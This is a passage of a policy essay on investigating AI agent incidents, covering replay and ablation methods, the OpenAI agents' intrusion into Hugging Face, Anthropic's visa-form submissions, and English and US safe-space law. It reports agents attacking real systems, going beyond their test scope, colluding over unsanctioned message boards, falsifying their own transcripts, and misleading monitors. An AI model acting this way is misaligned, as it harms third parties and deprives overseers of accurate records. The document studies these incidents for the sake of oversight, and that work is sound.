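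METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower initial investigations to establish basic facts sooner, much as the CSB publishes updates before its final reports. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR much of the access it asked for. A weakness of the plan, at least as The Decoder summarises it, is that it includes many questions about the model but few about the company that trained and tested it.

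### Running the event again

If an agent misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An investigator therefore needs about 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. That is 29 runs for a behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs, 299 for one that occurs in 1%, and about 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%. If 299 runs show no misbehaviour, the investigator can conclude that the true rate is probably below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

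Each run in Anthropic's four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so 299 of them would take roughly 3,000 to 10,000 hours, although many could run at the same time. Testing a remedy takes more runs. By the usual statistical standards, an investigator would need around 4,700 runs with the change and another 4,700 without it to show that it had halved a 1% rate.

Investigators can also restart a run from the middle and edit what the agent has just read. Anthropic's researchers did this with the transcript of its most serious incident, involving a model called Claude Mythos 5. Shortly before the model's harmful actions, they inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and in none without a reminder. The hospital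 in the wrong-lens case could not run this kind of test on its poster.

Replays can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In another incident, a model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. When the researchers replayed that moment, the same model stopped only about one time in 18, so someone who read only the original transcript might wrongly conclude that the model could be relied on to stop.

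Failing to reproduce a behaviour proves little if the conditions were different. In a large study, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that changes to a model's instructions, including clarifications, influenced unsanctioned behaviour about as much as strategic incentives did. An investigator who got the prompt slightly wrong could therefore miss the behaviour. They could also miss it by testing a newer version of the model or using a web page that had since been repaired.

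The agent's original environment is especially hard to restore, because the investigator cannot send the agent back into the victim's real systems. The rerun needs a replica, and the agent may notice and behave differently, so the rerun can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. When Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents, two of its newer models took severely harmful actions in just over 30% of runs of one scenario, but only when they had stated that the environment was fake. Nobody knows how often they would do the same on a real network. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rate.

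### Retraining without the suspect data

Investigators can begin by searching the training data, which takes less compute than retraining the model. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's practice sessions, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by correctly saying that the website or application was simulated. A person reading sessions at random would need to read about 12,000 for a 95% chance of finding one example, so the search has to be automated. But finding similar behaviour in training does not establish that training caused the incident.

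Ablation is a more direct test of whether the suspect data contributed to the behaviour. The developer retrains the model without that data, keeps everything else the same and compares the results. If the behaviour becomes much rarer, the removed data probably contributed to it.

Retraining a frontier model to test what caused an incident would probably cost many times the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's annual budget. One retrained model may not be enough to identify the cause, because two training runs can differ by chance. Removing ten suspect datasets one at a time would take ten more runs, and testing every combination of them would take about a thousand.

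A cheaper version starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Anthropic took a checkpoint of Mythos 5 and trained it on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It then tested this version and the finished Mythos 5 for "biased reasoning", which includes explaining away inconvenient evidence. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. An AI grader scored simulated tests, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but the experiment suggests that the extra tasks helped.

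Researchers can also give a model the suspect training and see how it behaves. Anthropic trained a variant of another model to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did. Such training can evidently produce this behaviour, but finding out whether it did so in OpenAI's models would require access to their training.

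### Twenty visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this happened once in May 2026 and 19 times in August. The 20 applications were for nonimmigrant visas, and all were incomplete. The State Department had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them, and the department reported no breach of its systems.

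Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms submitted to real websites as one of four categories of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. The company told officials in early October and published its account on 9 October. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations.

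An outside investigator would first check these facts against the original records. Under CAST, the hazard is that a test agent can send documents to a real authority, and the safety constraint is that test submissions must not reach a live service. The investigator would then look for the people or systems that were supposed to enforce that constraint.

An investigator would first need to find out why the practice form failed to load, and whether the test could have stopped automatically when it did. The tool records should list every address the agent opened. They might also show whether a filter was in place that could have blocked the State Department's address.

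The investigator would also try to work out why the agent went on to the real site. Its instructions may have told it to use only the practice copy, or they may just have said to complete the form. It would be useful to compare runs in which the practice copy failed and the agent gave up. The investigator would also need to check the model's training. Some of Mythos 5's training tasks were faulty, so the intended solution was unavailable, and in training the model sometimes submitted application forms with made-up personal details. This resemblance to the incident suggests that training may have contributed, but the investigator would have to establish whether the model in the visa tests had trained on similar tasks.

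At least two months passed between the application in May and those in August. If anyone saw the first one during that time, the company had a chance to prevent the other 19. In another case that Hoefer describes, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until late September. If a 30-day limit on keeping logs had applied to these tests, the record of the May application could have been erased before anyone looked for it.

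The rise from one application to 19 also needs an explanation. Anthropic may have run the test more often in August or used a different model, or the practice form may have broken more often. If the form failed in only 19 runs that month, the agent filed a real application every time, but if it failed in 1,900, the agent did so in 1% of them, and an investigator would need 299 reruns with a broken form to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen again.

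Managers would have to explain why a test meant to use a practice form had access to the live web, and who had approved that. The State Department might also need to explain why its website let a machine submit 20 incomplete applications, but an AI board with powers only over developers could not require it to do so.

Completely cutting off web access is a strong remedy because an agent cannot submit a form it cannot reach. An instruction not to submit real forms would be much weaker, as the fading reminder in Anthropic's replays suggests. But customers will use these agents on the live web, and if the tendency to look for another way to finish a blocked task comes from training, closing off the company's test network will not remove it.

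### Is there a root cause in the training?

AI companies might seem to be adopting root cause analysis just as hospitals are giving it up. Peerally and colleagues warned hospitals against looking for a single "root cause". But METR wants outsiders to look for root causes in a model's training, and according to Hoefer, voluntary guidance that US agencies published in October 2026 also calls for root cause analysis.

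The two positions are closer than the shared term suggests. In Card's example, one team traced a medication error to a printer and another traced the same error to the ward's culture, but neither could rerun the morning with a better printer to see whether the error would still happen. AI investigators can make that kind of comparison with replays and ablation, so they can find evidence against a proposed cause. METR also asks whether the planned fixes would work, which the hospital in the wrong-lens case apparently never tested for its own fixes.

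An incident may have no single cause, however good the experiments are. Anthropic searched for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar problem at OpenAI, where an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem together. If so, removing any one of them could have fixed the problem and made that change look like the root cause. Conversely, if either of two datasets is enough to produce a behaviour, removing only one changes nothing, and an investigator who tests them separately could wrongly rule out both.

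The intrusions at Anthropic also had causes outside the model. The company believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also says its models should behave properly when isolation fails. Either safeguard could have prevented the harm, so it makes little sense to call either failure the root cause.

Even with a well-supported finding about a model's training, an investigator would need to examine the decisions people made. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of the tasks that teach a model to accept failure and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. The company released it and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. A finding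 that the training tasks were missing would be accurate, but it would omit the decision to release the model. The CSB's investigators would want to know how much worse a model has to score before the company holds it back, and who at the company has the authority to insist on holding it back.

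## What did outside investigators achieve at AI companies in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Eight days after OpenAI publicly took responsibility, it let three outsiders into its offices to study what the agents had done and why. The outsiders had no subpoena or statutory authority, so they could see only what OpenAI chose to show them.

### The terms at OpenAI

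Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their inquiry in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and took part under contract with METR.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July, the day after METR published its plan for such inquiries. Six resembled the plan's questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark (the hacking tasks the agents were attempting) had contributed to the misbehaviour.

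OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of it. That excluded earlier episodes in training, where agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and the days after 13 July, when agents got further into OpenAI's systems. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. The investigation also left out three topics from METR's plan: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

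The inquiry was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, which brought the total to six days on site. They took no payment, in line with METR's standard policy, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how the company had assembled the data. CSB investigators would also have wanted to question whoever approved the tests, but management decisions were outside the agreed scope.

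The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out replays like the ones Anthropic used to test what would have stopped its own model. The investigators had to rely on the records instead.

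### What the outsiders added

According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI first explained that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each one, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore have left them with the same reason to attack.

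The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had already disclosed the message board in a conference talk on 5 August, so the investigators' contribution was the numbers and the motive. They found no agent that had tried to warn a human, though a handful briefly considered it.

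Wijk and colleagues' most useful finding for future investigators was that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record, so that it appeared to have run one command when it had run another. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones, since a successful falsification might leave no trace.

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, 26 August. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the report showed that the company had not realised its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The company conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

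Safety boards exist to answer questions such as why nobody noticed for a week, but here only OpenAI had permission to answer it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained little self-reflection about the company's decisions and safety culture, and found the outsiders' report far more revealing. But the outsiders had no mandate to investigate those subjects. Whereas the CSB had examined senior executives' decisions at BP, nobody from outside did so at OpenAI.

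### Most of the transcripts were missing

On their first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much of the relevant activity the search had caught, the investigators returned for a second visit, drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the transcripts for only three of those.

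OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a much simpler search for any agent that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They learned only during this third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, so a report written after the planned two days would have missed the falsification.

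The episode doesn't suggest that OpenAI was hiding anything. Anthropic's first search of its own records also missed some transcripts. A company can be willing to help and still hand over the wrong files, because it has to decide what is relevant before anyone understands what happened. An investigator therefore needs two sets of records that should match, such as the messages and the transcripts of the agents that sent them, and enough authority to ask for more if the two don't match.

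The outside investigators had little authority to demand data from OpenAI, whereas a safety board with subpoena power could have required it. On 3 August they proposed collecting broader data, but said they could proceed without it if their report explained the limits. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying that collecting the data would take substantial extra time. Less than two weeks later, after the test had shown how much was missing, OpenAI supplied most of what the investigators needed.

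### AI agents as assistant investigators

Semafor estimated that the transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. Three people could not read that in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack were based on the same model.

These assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. More subtly, they tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's software, with an innocent description. The assistant's summary did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. A second assistant, asked to review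 the case, suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness, since other agents had approved the change.

Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested new monitoring software on its most serious incident. The software would have missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake.

Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their assistants had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They checked samples by hand where they could, but lacked the time to read much of the assistants' output in three of their twelve searches, including the one for attempts to evade security checks. A future investigator could reduce the risk by having models from different developers analyse the same transcripts, with people reading a random sample. That would cost more and require the company to let a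 competitor's model process its confidential records, which it might well refuse. A public body could avoid the confidentiality problem by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers.

### Who had the last word?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators had secured the right to describe the inquiry's general scope and terms, and a statement at the top of the report says that the text discloses any removal important to their conclusions. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

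The investigators revised successive drafts in response to OpenAI's comments, including comments on emphasis and tone. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. A safety board with legal powers would feel this pressure much less. The CSB, for example, can enter a refinery without the owner's invitation.

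Critics focused on this dependence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They pointed out that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and called for a federal body. Other critics thought the team too small and the scope too narrow. They also objected to calling a report independent when its subject could redact it, and such a report would not count as independent under European aviation law.

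Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming, that the company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and that the exercise set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI did more than a purely defensive company would have. It repeated the test that showed its data was incomplete, then supplied the missing data. The inquiry took four weeks from agreement to publication, while the CSB's recent investigations have taken a year or more, although they cover far more ground.

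Lawmakers also heard from a witness outside the companies when METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) argued that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done.

The findings about the agents therefore look well supported, particularly those based on the nearly complete set of transcripts. The report is a poor guide to whether OpenAI managed its tests competently, because OpenAI had agreed only to an inquiry into its agents.

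### A longer agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic published its first account of its own incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. In it, the company encouraged other AI developers to review their tests too. At that stage, it regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which its models attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation.

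By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had said. After replaying the incidents and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A company can evidently correct its own first account, even when the correction makes it look worse, though Anthropic needed more time to do so. Expecting an outside reader probably helped too, since staff found the fourth incident while preparing files for METR.

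Under the agreement that Anthropic announced in September, METR is to investigate all four incidents. The initial term is eight weeks, but the two sides can agree to extend it, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. The terms are considerably better than OpenAI's. Employees may share confidential information with METR. It may also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for a pattern of similar behaviour, which the investigators at OpenAI had to leave out.

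Anthropic can consent only on its own behalf, however. The contractor Irregular built the tests in which all four incidents occurred. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue in a single test scenario. If that is right, an investigator would want to start with Irregular, but Anthropic cannot order Irregular's staff to talk. Irregular also held back its own account until all the customers concerned had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. That may have been considerate to them, but other companies running similar tests had to wait longer for the account.

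### What readers cannot check

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, so METR could compare them and judge what the public version left out.

An invited reviewer can also reach an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. But METR relied partly on material that Anthropic had not published, so outsiders could not examine all the evidence when judging who was right.

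METR's partial solution is a short statement about redactions. One appears at the top of the Hugging Face report, and another in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The statement is useful, but in it METR vouches only for material that mattered to its own conclusions. Someone reading the Hugging Face report to learn whether training caused the behaviour might care a great deal about the redacted context on how OpenAI trained the model, although the investigators did not need it to answer their seven questions.

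OpenAI did not have to show that publication would do it any harm. The CSB's rule on trade secrets is stricter, because a company has to show that publication would probably do it substantial harm.

### Two reports on the same event

Victims of an incident have their own evidence and can publish it without being invited to. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's technical account followed on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's full report. Forlini noted that the account included specific lines of code and evidence from the company's systems.

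In a smaller case in October, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three such events, in which agents probed the site and impersonated Epoch's staff but reached no private data.

Trajectory, which was testing AI agents, and Epoch, the affected organisation, each published a report on the same day in November. Neely (2026) reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's site for answers that did not exist. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. Trajectory also disclosed a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. The inquiry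 at OpenAI could not have made such a finding because staffing and supervision were outside its scope.

Epoch proposed that testers should, at minimum, get informed consent before a test, monitor it while it runs, and report fully afterwards. The consent requirement would have given Epoch a chance to refuse.

Neely argues that both organisations were candid because each knew that the other would publish. This is plausible, since Epoch might have reported the second return to the live site if Trajectory had left it out. But Neely admits that two reports are thin evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. The arrangement also depends on an affected party that notices the intrusion, keeps good records and has someone able to write them up. Epoch studies AI, but a dentist's office whose server an agent had briefly used would probably never know, and the tester's report would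 then be the only one.

The terms differed in each case. The entries for Anthropic follow the company's own summary of its agreement with METR.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the scope** | OpenAI set the dates; the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request | Set by agreement; covers four incidents | Each organisation, for its own report |
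| **Length** | Six days on site; four weeks from agreement to publication | Eight weeks at first, with extension by mutual agreement | Reports published the month after the events |
| **Model access** | None to the main model; free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis | "Wide-ranging access", including transcripts and staff; the summary does not specify models | Trajectory ran the agents; Epoch saw what they did to its site |
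| **Payment** | None, apart from about $400,000 in free model use | Not in the summary; METR's standard policy is to take none, though it accepts free model use | No outside investigator to pay |
| **Redaction** | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Not in the summary | Each organisation decided what to put in its own report |
| **Right to publish** | Yes, subject to OpenAI's redactions | Not in the summary | Each published its own account |

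## Should what witnesses say be kept from regulators, courts and the public?

No statute protected what nine OpenAI researchers told METR and Redwood in the summer of 2026. About five weeks after the investigators published their report, OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact, for reasons the two sides dispute. In England, hospital staff who speak to HSSIB have a legal "safe space", which bars investigators from passing on what people tell them except in narrow cases.

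### The argument for a safe space

The argument has four premises:

1. People who know what went wrong are afraid to say so.
2. A legal promise of secrecy makes them less afraid.
3. Franker accounts lead to better findings.
4. Better findings prevent more harm than disclosing the accounts would.

Fear is the easiest of these to document. Jeremy Hunt told the Health and Social Care Committee that when a surgeon has broken a regulation, hospitals often "just fire" the surgeon, and the anaesthetist in the heparin case also lost their job. Employees at AI companies may also stand to lose a lot of money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after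 press coverage.

The evidence that secrecy reduces the fear is thinner, and most of it comes from people who run or founded the investigating bodies. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, told the committee that hospitals trust HSSIB not to name them, and that many ask its investigators to visit when it opens a case. After the 2015 Shoreham air crash, which killed 11 people, the police asked the High Court for what people had told the air accident investigators. Carl Macrae, a University of Nottingham professor who also gave evidence, said the court refused because disclosure would discourage others from talking in future. The judge was predicting how witnesses would behave, though the prediction was probably sensible.

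HSSIB's predecessor had no such protection in an Act of Parliament, so a researcher might get a better test by comparing what staff disclosed before and after October 2023. The comparison would be rough, because HSSIB gained the power to compel witnesses at the same time. A promise of secrecy also cannot reassure staff who have never heard of it, and Benneyworth accepted that HSSIB needed to do more to make itself known.

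Frank witnesses seem to tell investigators things that are not in the files. HSSIB's *Sharing information* gives examples such as strained relationships within a team, earlier warnings that managers ignored, and decisions that damaged the wider safety culture. Hunt imagined a surgeon who admits to being tired on the morning of a fatal operation. HSSIB could then ask why surgeons arrive at work tired, which it might never think to ask if the surgeon kept quiet.

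But a frank account can still be wrong, and a witness who speaks in confidence can blame a colleague who isn't there to answer. To address this, English law makes it an offence to knowingly give HSSIB false information and requires HSSIB to send a draft of its report to anyone the report could harm. If HSSIB doesn't take their comments into account, it has to explain why.

The last premise is the hardest to test. Benneyworth said that one recommendation, on tears in the body's main artery, had been shown to save 300 lives a year. That would support secrecy only if the recommendation depended on something people would not have said openly. Disclosure can also save lives, for example by letting a regulator close a dangerous unit sooner. I know of no study that has compared the two effects, and Parliament did not assume that secrecy always outweighs disclosure, since it allowed a court to order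 disclosure in a particular case.

### What HSSIB must keep secret

Part 4 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* protects more than interviews. "Protected material" is any information, document, equipment or other item that HSSIB or its staff hold for an investigation, that relates to a patient safety incident, and that is not already lawfully public. A recorded interview, a copy of a staff rota and a faulty pump would qualify. The protection applies even if HSSIB decides not to investigate the incident.

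HSSIB and its staff must not disclose this material, and staff remain bound after they leave. Anyone who discloses it knowingly or recklessly, while knowing or suspecting that the law forbids it, commits an offence and can be fined. The same applies to an outsider who receives protected material in a draft report and passes it on without a reasonable excuse. Other authorities generally cannot use their legal powers to demand the material from HSSIB or seize it.

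Schedule 14 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* sets out the exceptions:

- **The investigation itself.** HSSIB may share material when this is necessary for its own work, such as consulting an outside expert.
- **Offences against the investigation.** It may share material to help investigate or prosecute someone for obstructing or misleading it, or for leaking protected material.
- **Danger.** It may share material when this is necessary to address a "serious and continuing risk" to a patient or the public. The recipient must be in a position to address the risk, and HSSIB may disclose only as much as the recipient needs for that.
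- **A court order.** Anyone may ask the High Court to order disclosure for a stated purpose, and HSSIB may oppose the request.

The High Court can order disclosure only if it finds that the interests of justice outweigh any damage to efforts to make health care safer and the risk that people will become less willing to give information to current and future investigations. A grieving family's wish to know the truth would count as part of the interests of justice, but the family would have to argue its case against HSSIB in court.

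HSSIB's reports are protected separately. Employment tribunals, professional regulators and courts deciding civil or criminal liability cannot admit them as evidence unless the High Court, applying a similar test, allows it. HSSIB may include protected material in a report if the benefit to patient safety outweighs the same two harms, but it may not name a witness or anyone involved in the incident without their consent.

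Witnesses can also refuse to hand over anything that might incriminate them. HSSIB can compel a surgeon to attend an interview but not to admit to a crime. It therefore depends on witnesses to volunteer some of the most useful admissions, and a promise of secrecy probably matters most for these.

The promise has two weak points. A minister can create further exceptions by regulation, but these may cover only a kind of material or a purpose, not a particular incident, so a minister could not use them to disclose one embarrassing file. The rule is also easy to misdescribe, and a nurse who hears it misdescribed might well decide to say less. Benneyworth told MPs that HSSIB could release information if there was criminal liability or a significant regulatory breach, but Schedule 14 contains no general exception for either.

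### The narrower American rule

The CSB's statute bars anyone from using the board's conclusions, findings or recommendations in a lawsuit for damages over an accident it investigated. If a jury could rely on the board's opinion about the cause, companies and claimants would both treat the investigation as the start of the trial. Congress keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits for much the same reason.

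The rule protects the board's opinions. It does not keep what an operator told investigators confidential, and it does not cover criminal trials or a regulator's enforcement cases. After Texas City, a lawyer for an injured contractor could not have shown the jury the CSB's finding about BP's cost-cutting, but could have read about the cost target in the published report and then demanded from BP the memos the report drew on.

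| | HSSIB | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| **What a witness said** | Secret, unless an exception applies | Not covered by the bar on damages suits |
| **The report in a damages suit** | Inadmissible unless the High Court allows it | The board's conclusions, findings and recommendations are inadmissible |
| **The report in a criminal or regulatory case** | Inadmissible unless the High Court allows it | Not covered by the bar |
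| **The company's or hospital's own records** | Other authorities can still use their powers to get them from the hospital | Regulators and litigants can still demand them from the company |

The American rule may be enough for a company worried about damages, but it gives much less protection to an employee who fears dismissal, because the employer's lawyers may eventually read what the employee said.

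### Objections from families, the ombudsman and regulators

Bereaved relatives may know less than strangers do about how a family member died. In Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a solicitor describes a client who had asked to see documents from an investigation. The solicitor believed the client had an arguable right to them before the 2022 Act cast "a cloak of secrecy" over the investigators' work.

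HSSIB replies that the family has other routes, and it checks whether the hospital has met its duty to tell them the truth. Other investigators may interview the same staff and get the same medical records. This is a good answer for records but a weaker one for what staff remember, because if the hospital's lawyers have advised them not to talk, HSSIB's file might hold the only frank account. Supporters of the safe space can say that without it there would be no frank account. They may be right, but their argument depends on the second premise, for which there is little evidence.

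The health ombudsman, who investigates complaints that the NHS has failed to resolve, objected to the rule while Parliament was considering it. The ombudsman can normally demand evidence from whoever holds it, but must ask the High Court for anything in HSSIB's files. Coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, are in a similar position. The government first intended to give them access, according to MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the health services safety investigations body*, but Schedule 14 has no exception for them. The journal's publisher, which defends doctors in legal cases, campaigned for a stronger safe space.

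Both officials could reasonably say they serve the public as much as HSSIB does. But a witness has no reason to care which official passes on a confession. If the ombudsman quoted the confession in a published decision on a complaint, the hospital could read it. Requiring both officials to go to court seems a fair compromise, provided the court can act quickly.

Regulators have a more urgent complaint, because a confidential interview might reveal a danger to the next patient. The exception for serious and continuing risks is meant for such cases. Suppose a nurse tells HSSIB that a ward is still using a pump that delivers the wrong dose. HSSIB can tell the hospital or the regulator about the pump without revealing who reported it. But the law doesn't require HSSIB to give this warning, so a regulator must trust its chief investigator to recognise the danger and act on it. An AI law should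 require the investigating body to give such warnings.

A regulator could instead run the investigations itself, but witnesses might not believe that one part of an organisation would keep secrets from another. *Moving NHS safety body into CQC could have 'chilling effect' for whistleblowers* (Pye, 2026) reports that the CQC was among those who warned MPs that its planned takeover of HSSIB would threaten the safe space.

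### Three kinds of secret at an AI company

HSSIB's law treats an interview and a photocopied document the same way. An AI law should have separate rules for witness statements, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, because each is kept secret for a different reason.

Witness statements need the strongest protection. If an engineer admits ignoring strange traffic on a test network, the board should keep the engineer's words from the employer, regulators and litigants, unless a court orders disclosure under something like the English test. The board could still publish the finding that staff had noticed the traffic and had no clear way to report it. But hiding the engineer's identity may be difficult. If only four people had access to the network, their manager might guess who talked.

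A board with a subpoena can get **trade secrets**, such as a company's training records, even if the company is unwilling to share them. The company's legitimate concern is that a competitor might read them, and the CSB's rule on trade secrets addresses that. A regulator is not a competitor, so it should be able to see the records.

Someone other than the board also has to keep the records. A hospital normally keeps its own copy of a patient's notes, but an AI company may delete its logs after 30 days. If the board held the only copy and had a secrecy rule like HSSIB's, the victim of an intrusion would have to go to the High Court, or its equivalent, to see the evidence. The law should therefore require the company to preserve the originals, and should not keep a record secret merely because the board has a copy.

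**Details that would help attackers**, such as an unrepaired flaw in a widely used testing tool, should be secret only while they are dangerous. Other companies using the tool need to know about the flaw at once. HSSIB's danger exception is a good model because it gives those who can act on the information only what they need. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others can share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but adds that it is unclear how the agreement works in practice. A board could send the same kind of warning to companies outside the agreement, then publish the details once the flaw is fixed.

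One transcript may contain all three kinds of secret: an employee's comment, a description of the training method and a working password. In its report, the board should give the reason for each redaction. Readers could then challenge a doubtful claim of commercial harm without asking for the password, and the board would know which passages to restore later.

### Would safe harbours reward negligence?

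A safe space protects people who talk to investigators, while a safe harbour protects a company that meets certain conditions from some legal consequences. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage companies to report incidents early and candidly. A company that expects its report to be used against it in a lawsuit has a reason to delay the report or let its lawyers make it vague.

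Whether protecting companies that report incidents would reward negligence depends on what they are protected from. The CSB's 30-day window for corrections excuses only honest mistakes in a company's report. A more generous rule would stop regulators and claimants from using the report as evidence, but they could still prove the same facts from the company's logs. I think an AI board could safely offer both protections.

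Immunity for the incident itself is much riskier. Suppose a developer can isolate its test network for $1 million, and without isolation there is a 10% chance that its agents will do $20 million of damage to someone else. The expected damage is $2 million, so a developer that has to pay for the damage should isolate the network. If prompt reporting removes that liability, the developer saves money by skipping the isolation and reporting any damage promptly. The victim would then bear the loss, though the developer's reputation would still suffer.

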